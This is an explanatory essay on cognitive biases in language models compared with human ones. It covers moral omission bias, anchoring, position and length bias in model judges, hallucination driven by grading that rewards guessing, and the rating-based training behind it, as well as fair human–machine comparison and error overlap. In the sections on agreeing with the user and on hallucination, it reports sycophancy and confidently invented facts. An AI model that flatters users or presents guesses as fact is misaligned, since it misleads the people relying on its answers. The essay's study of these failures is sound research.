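Imitation explains a model's bias less completely when that bias is stronger than ours. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. An early version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models showed more omission bias than people did, usually preferring doing nothing to taking an action. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed this bias in more realistic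 dilemmas, where people didn't.

A model could amplify a human tendency by always giving the most common answer. If 60 per cent of people would do nothing, such a model would do nothing every time. This can't explain the results on the realistic dilemmas if most people showed no preference for inaction there. Perhaps the companies had trained their models to be cautious.

Omission bias is also not clearly an error, since many moral traditions and most legal systems treat harming someone as worse than failing to help. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. This tendency is harder to defend, because rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were also highly sensitive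 to the experimenter's choice of format, including changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

### Warnings and longer reasoning

Explaining a bias to people often fails to remove it, and the same seems true of models. McShane and colleagues added the American Statistical Association's warning against relying on a threshold to their prompts, but it didn't help. They suspect that mentioning thresholds made the models pay more attention to them. Bad advice had a much larger effect. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer and another model's mistaken reasoning, scores fell by 34 per cent on average.

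Studies have found mixed results on whether longer reasoning reduces bias in models. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues. Wording affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of models that reason before they answer. Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answered immediately and found no reliable difference in the size of their biases. His test was narrow because GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per question, however many he allowed.

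In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce biases by intervening inside the models. They first tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 on four groups of biases. A misleading feature such as an anchor moved the models' judgements by an average of 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. The order of the options mattered much more. When the models compared two items, 30 to 66 per cent of their choices depended on which came first. A prompt that warned against bias greatly reduced the preference for the first option on a list but made the models slightly worse at the judgement tasks.

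The researchers then compared the activity inside Llama and Qwen after two kinds of advice, one recommending a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. A simple statistical test could tell the two apart 98 per cent of the time, but it may have detected the different words used in the advice. Adjusting the activity along the difference between the two cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent, which is better evidence that the researchers had found something connected with the biases. For the judgement biases, the adjustment also lowered Qwen's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 points.

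### What models' errors say about human ones

When a model makes the same error as people, most explanations of the human error remain possible. A model that chooses "feminist bank teller" may be repeating what people say about Linda, or it may have learned from ordinary conversation to read "bank teller" as excluding feminists, as some participants apparently did. Its answer may also reflect which words tend to occur together, which is close to judging by resemblance. The result does show that the error can occur without a cause the model lacks, such as boredom in a psychology laboratory, though boredom might still cause the error in people.

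If a model makes no errors on a question, and contamination isn't the reason, then the question contains enough information to answer it and its wording doesn't force a misreading. That counts against blaming people's errors on the question alone, but it doesn't show why people fail or whether they could learn to succeed. The gynaecologists' improvement after training is much better evidence about that.

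An unbiased answer isn't always the most useful one. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that a doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate rather than its death rate because the alternatives are worse. In that case the wording gives the patient useful information, and a model that ignored it would be more consistent but would miss that information.

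We learn the most about people when models make different errors from theirs, because this shows that a question can be answered wrongly in more than one direction. Jhang told models how a story had ended, then asked them to set that aside and judge how likely the ending had been. People usually rate it too high, which is hindsight bias. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the endings as slightly less likely than they did without knowing them, perhaps because they overcorrected. So the task itself doesn't force ratings upward, and an explanation of hindsight bias has to include something about people, such as how they remember what they used to think.

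This argument works only if the models understood the question as people do. Kraishan's models also leaned the opposite way from people on loss aversion, but he notes that anyone who maximised the average payment would do the same. If the models were doing that, they would differ from people in their aim rather than in the mistakes they make.

### Predicting a bias without having it

A model can also predict a bias that it doesn't have. It might answer "bank teller" when asked which statement about Linda is more probable, and "feminist bank teller" when asked which one most students choose. Both answers would be correct. A company that wants advice needs the first, while a psychologist who wants to simulate an experiment needs the second.

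In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) studied whether language models could predict the biased decisions of 1,648 participants. Each person had an easy or a demanding conversation with a chatbot and then faced one of six classic choices. Three tested framing, and three tested status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. People showed a clear bias in six of the 12 comparisons (six choices after each of two kinds of conversation). The researchers then gave models the participants' personal details and conversations and had the models answer in their place.

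| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Reproduced a bias that people showed | Showed no bias where people showed none |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a participant in a research study" | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Answer naturally, as a human participant | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Be highly susceptible to cognitive biases | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Telling GPT-4.1 to be biased made it a worse predictor, because it showed biases that the participants didn't have. It was right in 7 of the 12 comparisons, while a program that always predicted a bias would be right in 6. The newer GPT-5 matched people in only 4 of the 12 with the simplest instruction, so a more advanced model doesn't necessarily imitate people better.

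GPT-4.1 also matched people in 9 of the 12 when it received only the choice, with no role to play or personal details. Its success with the simpler instructions may therefore come from its own biases, which happened to resemble the participants', rather than from knowledge of how people behave. In the choice between two college jobs, its bias was about five times as large as theirs, as expected if it nearly always gave the majority's answer.

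Predictions about individuals were also weak. The earlier conversation raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 62 to 76 per cent on an investment decision, but the model predicted the choice of restaurant correctly only 48 per cent of the time. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, accuracy barely changed, so the replies apparently contributed very little to the predictions.

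A model's accurate knowledge can make it worse at predicting people's answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people with digital twins, which are models that play the part of particular participants. The twins that ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reproduced the Linda effect well. But on a version of the question about African countries in the United Nations, people's estimates averaged 26 after a low anchor and 48 after a high one, while the twins' averaged 52 and 54. The twins' estimates were much closer to the correct number, 54, and the anchor changed them far less than it changed people's.

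## Errors peculiar to machines and how to compare them with ours

A test written for people is a poor way to find errors that people never make, so researchers have started a second list, of errors they first noticed in language models. A model hallucinates when it presents an invented fact as true. A model with position bias tends to choose an answer because of where it appears, and a sycophantic model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. A model with the reversal curse can name a film star's mother but may fail to name the star when given the mother's name. GPT-type models learn to predict each word from the words before it, and training on a fact in one order doesn't carry over to the reverse order.

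Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey hundreds of studies of such errors. They separate failures that come from a model's basic design, failures confined to one kind of task, and failures of robustness, in which a trivial change to the question changes the answer. They trace models' cognitive biases to three causes. Only one is simple imitation of human mistakes, which appear in the training text. The other two are the models' design, which favours some positions in the text over others, and later training, in which people with biases of their own rate the answers.

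Some names on the new list come from psychology but have changed their meaning. Compassion fade in people is the tendency to feel less compassion as the number of people in need grows. *BiasScope* (2026) uses the term for a grading model's tendency to treat an answer differently because the prompt attributes it to a famous model. One name now covers two phenomena, which is the reverse of a jangle fallacy. *BiasScope* also automates the search for new biases in grading models, so this list could grow even faster than the human one.

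### Why models invent facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess on a hard exam, and they explain hallucination in two stages.

In the first stage of training, a model learns from text which words are likely to come next. With enough text, it makes few spelling mistakes, because spelling follows rules. But no rule predicts a stranger's birthday, and a model that can't distinguish the true date from the other 364 will produce a false one just as fluently.

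The second stage is grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $c$ points. With a probability $p$ of being right, guessing pays only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

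If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main existing tests to change their scoring, because adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place. Human raters can add to the problem because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which rewards a model for sounding sure.

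*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues of a stronger claim, that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. But they count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know" when an answer exists. The proof also doesn't show how often a model must invent things. The same article cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice questions. If so, models have some of the information they would need to withhold doubtful answers, and the usual scoring discourages them from using it.

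### Models that grade answers

Companies now use language models to grade other models' work. The grading model, or judge, usually reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. Researchers test for position bias by swapping the order of the answers and asking again.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that models used as judges favoured the first answer in every language tested. This is partly due to their design, since models tend to give more weight to earlier text. Judges can also favour longer answers. When human raters called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, it picked the longer answer 69 per cent of the time. People tend to like longer answers too, so a model trained on their ratings can pick up the preference and exaggerate it.

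Studies of position bias can seem to disagree because they measure different things. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that when gpt-oss-120b was the judge, each position's share of wins was less than 4 percentage points from one half. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the answers reversed the same model's verdict in 24 per cent of pairs. The tasks differed, but both figures could be true of a single task. For example, a judge might always pick the first position in 16 per cent of pairs, always pick the second in 8 per cent, and ignore the order in the rest. Its verdict would depend on the order in 24 per cent of pairs, but the first position would win only 54 per cent of the time because the opposing preferences would mostly cancel out.

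### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy probably comes largely from the way companies use human ratings to train models. After a model has learned from text, people compare pairs of its answers. A second model is trained to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company then adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

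Even a slight preference could have a large effect. If raters choosing between two equally good answers pick the one that agrees with them 55 per cent of the time, the second model correctly learns that agreement raises the rating a little. A model adjusted to get the highest possible rating would then agree every time. Developers usually limit this adjustment, so the real effect should be smaller.

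Other people's opinions can sway models used as judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared ordinary language models with decision models such as Jev. They cite a study in which adding an observer's opinion to the input changed 12.1 per cent of Jev's decisions, while adding two unrelated sentences changed 4.6 per cent. In their own experiment, they told judges that most people preferred the worse answer. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, this changed 6 more verdicts in 100 than simply repeating the prompt did. For two decision models built from it, the differences were 26 and 27. Something in the conversion made them more deferential, but the experiment can't show what it was.

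### Errors that expire

An entry on the list of machine biases can go out of date when a new model comes out. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of verdicts by one model judge from 2024 and 21% by another, again more than chance would explain. For five language models from 2026, it changed at most 6%. The preference for length reversed, with GPT-3.5 Turbo favoring padded answers and the 2026 models marking them down. The newer models sometimes rejected the better answer once it was padded. Because the prompt told them to ignore length, this counts as an error, although padding can also make an answer less clear.

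Position bias persists in some models. All eight decision models had it, and swapping the order of the answers reversed 53 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts on summaries. A claim that "language models prefer the first answer" therefore needs the name of a model and a date.

Whole tests can also become outdated. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules the player must work out. When it launched, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to R&D World, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this newer model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software. With software made for OpenAI's models, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed.

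Human biases don't disappear in this way. Anchoring was as easy to find in 2014 as in the 1970s. Training one gynaecologist to use natural frequencies doesn't help others who haven't been trained, while a company that fixes an error in a model can fix it in every copy.

### "People err too"

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued in Nature that current language models are generally intelligent. One objection is that models hallucinate. They reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases, and often state their mistakes with confidence. Their argument has four steps:

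1. People are generally intelligent.
2. People confidently make errors of memory and judgement.
3. Such errors are therefore compatible with general intelligence.
4. Similar errors therefore don't show that machines lack it.

This argument answers anyone who thinks intelligence requires perfection. A few real human errors are enough to support it, so it holds whether the list of biases has 42 entries or 245, and however many of them replicate. *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, 2026), a review of 363 articles, also finds that people and models share weaknesses such as biases and distorted memories.

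But the argument only removes an objection. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that the positive case rests on what models can do, from ordinary conversation to gold-medal performance in olympiads. The fourth step also depends on the word "similar", because a program that answered at random would make mistakes too, and the fact that people also make mistakes would not be a good defense of it.

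In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Elisa Freschi argued that a model picks the wrong statistical association rather than hallucinating, so its mistakes can be completely different from ours. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that even identical answers can come from different processes. In one study they describe, models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident.

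Chen and colleagues can answer that intelligence doesn't have to work as it does in people. That seems right if the only question is whether to call a machine intelligent, but how the machine works matters much more for predicting what it will do next. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph, because in people these abilities usually go together. We can't assume the same of a machine that acquired its abilities in another way.

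In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that the comparison between people and models treats both as black boxes, although engineers built the models. He argues that we know models work by predicting tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without assuming that they understand. He would accept a claim of general intelligence only if a machine's known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it does.

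This standard is too strict. It would rule out any machine we fully understood, however capable, and it would also rule out people if we had a complete neuroscience. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it finds a particular proof. But how a system was made can affect how we should interpret its behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, compares the problem to recognising fruit in a shop. A quick look is normally enough, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Companies train models on human writing, so human-sounding answers from a model are weaker evidence of a human-like mind than the same answers from a person.

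Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that general intelligence requires reliability, which current systems lack. A hospital or a bank needs to know how often a model will fail, however general intelligence is defined.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the right answer 97.8 per cent of the time, and its chance of getting a whole group right, with four attempts at each variant, was 92.4 per cent. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figures were 91.2 and 63.0 per cent. Across the models, about half of the shortfall on whole groups came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking several times and taking the most common answer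 can help only with the second kind.

The people in the study answered each question once and got 90.8 per cent right on the original version of each group. If every answer had an independent 90.8 per cent chance of being right, a person would get 16 in a row only 21 per cent of the time. People's errors are probably not fully independent, but the study didn't test this by asking them 16 times. Reliability is the right thing to care about, but this study doesn't show that people are more reliable than machines.

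### What makes a comparison fair

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that researchers often mistake a difference in test conditions for a difference in ability. He recommended "species-fair" comparisons, which place humans and machines under equivalent constraints.

Instructions are the easiest condition to get wrong when comparing people with machines. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), human reviewers and a model sorted wrong answers into types of reasoning failure, but the reviewers worked from a narrower definition. When the researchers gave the same model the reviewers' exact instructions for 142 items, its labels changed. Part of the apparent disagreement between the reviewers and the model therefore came from their different instructions.

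Practice also affects these comparisons. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen re-examined a finding that language models handle deeply nested sentences worse than people. The people had received instructions and training, but the models had not. When given a short prompt with examples, large models did better than the people had.

Time and memory are harder to equalise. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's software, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The lower score was therefore a poor measure of what the model could do. Changing the amount of reasoning can also help identify the cause of an error. When Kelly and colleagues reduced it for Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's score for getting whole groups right fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on visual ones. Many of its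 visual errors apparently come from misperception, which longer reasoning doesn't correct.

The fair way to limit resources when comparing people and machines depends on the purpose of the test. In a discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* on Leiter Reports, one reader suggested giving both the same energy and space, and compared current tests to firing a projectile from a cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. Equal limits may suit a psychologist who wants to know how each system works. An employer choosing between them would rather see each with its normal tools.

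The choice of questions can also favour one side. Every original question in *Humanity's First Exam* had caused at least one of five models to fail in mid-2026, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of four people got right. A test built this way can't show whether people or models make more mistakes in general. Even so, 12 of the 18 models tested later that year scored higher in a single attempt than the people did, which shows how quickly a collection of machine failures can go out of date.

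### Whether two systems fail on the same questions

Two systems can have the same score and make completely different mistakes. To find out, researchers give both the same questions and count how often they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. They then subtract the agreement to expect by chance. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the chance agreement is

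$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be. If the two systems actually agree on 90 per cent of questions,

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.69.$$

The table shows three ways in which two systems could each get 80 out of 100 questions right.

| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Kappa |
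|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Mostly on the same questions | 75 | 10 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Never on the same question | 60 | 40 | 0 | −0.25 |

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied this measure to people and image-recognition networks. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa was 0.33 between people but about 0.07 between people and either ResNet-50 or CORnet-S. Between those two networks it was 0.71, even though engineers designed CORnet-S to resemble the primate visual system.

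Those networks are old, and newer models look somewhat more like people. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about images, the best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the human consensus. A person's kappa with the other participants was 0.63 in one viewing condition, but below 0.4 when people saw the images only briefly. Test conditions therefore affect how alike people seem, so models and people have to be compared under the same conditions. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports kappas between pairs of people from 0.15 to 0.81, so a machine's low kappa with one person doesn't show that its errors are unlike human ones.

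Kappa also can't be high when one system is much more accurate than the other. Suppose one is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. They would agree on 59 per cent of questions by chance. Even if the better system fails only on questions that the worse one also gets wrong, they agree on 65 per cent, so kappa can't exceed 0.15. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that such differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low agreement between people and networks.

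In *Humanity's First Exam*, the types of question that people found hardest tended to be the easiest for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models. The researchers had picked the questions to make models fail, which may have exaggerated the contrast. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) shows a weaker contrast. People got 86 questions about documents wrong, and most models reliably solved 24 of them, so many of the others were also difficult for models.

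Kappa doesn't show whether two systems gave the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to share errors.

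The errors that models share are a better reply to "people err too" than the observation that models sometimes fail. A second opinion helps much less when both doctors make the same mistake. People share biases as well, so a proper comparison would give the law questions to 15 lawyers and count their shared wrong answers.

### A famous proof and a test of research judgement

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes models that beat people at advanced mathematics but fail at some elementary problems. An extreme example of this unevenness came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the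 Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

A few months earlier, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Random guessing would match or beat the model's score about 4 per cent of the time. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models and reported that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

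The two tasks have very different norms. Lean checks a proof against fixed rules. TASTE scores a model by whether it agrees with researchers, and includes only judgements the researchers felt strongly about after discussion. A model could therefore lose points for being right when the researchers were wrong. That is unlikely to explain a score near chance, though, because a good judge of research should agree with experts more often than random guessing would.

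The test may also have given both the people and Fable 5 too little time. A reader of *TASTE* estimated on the website LessWrong that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. A better test would give both more time, carry out the proposed research, and score their predictions against the results.
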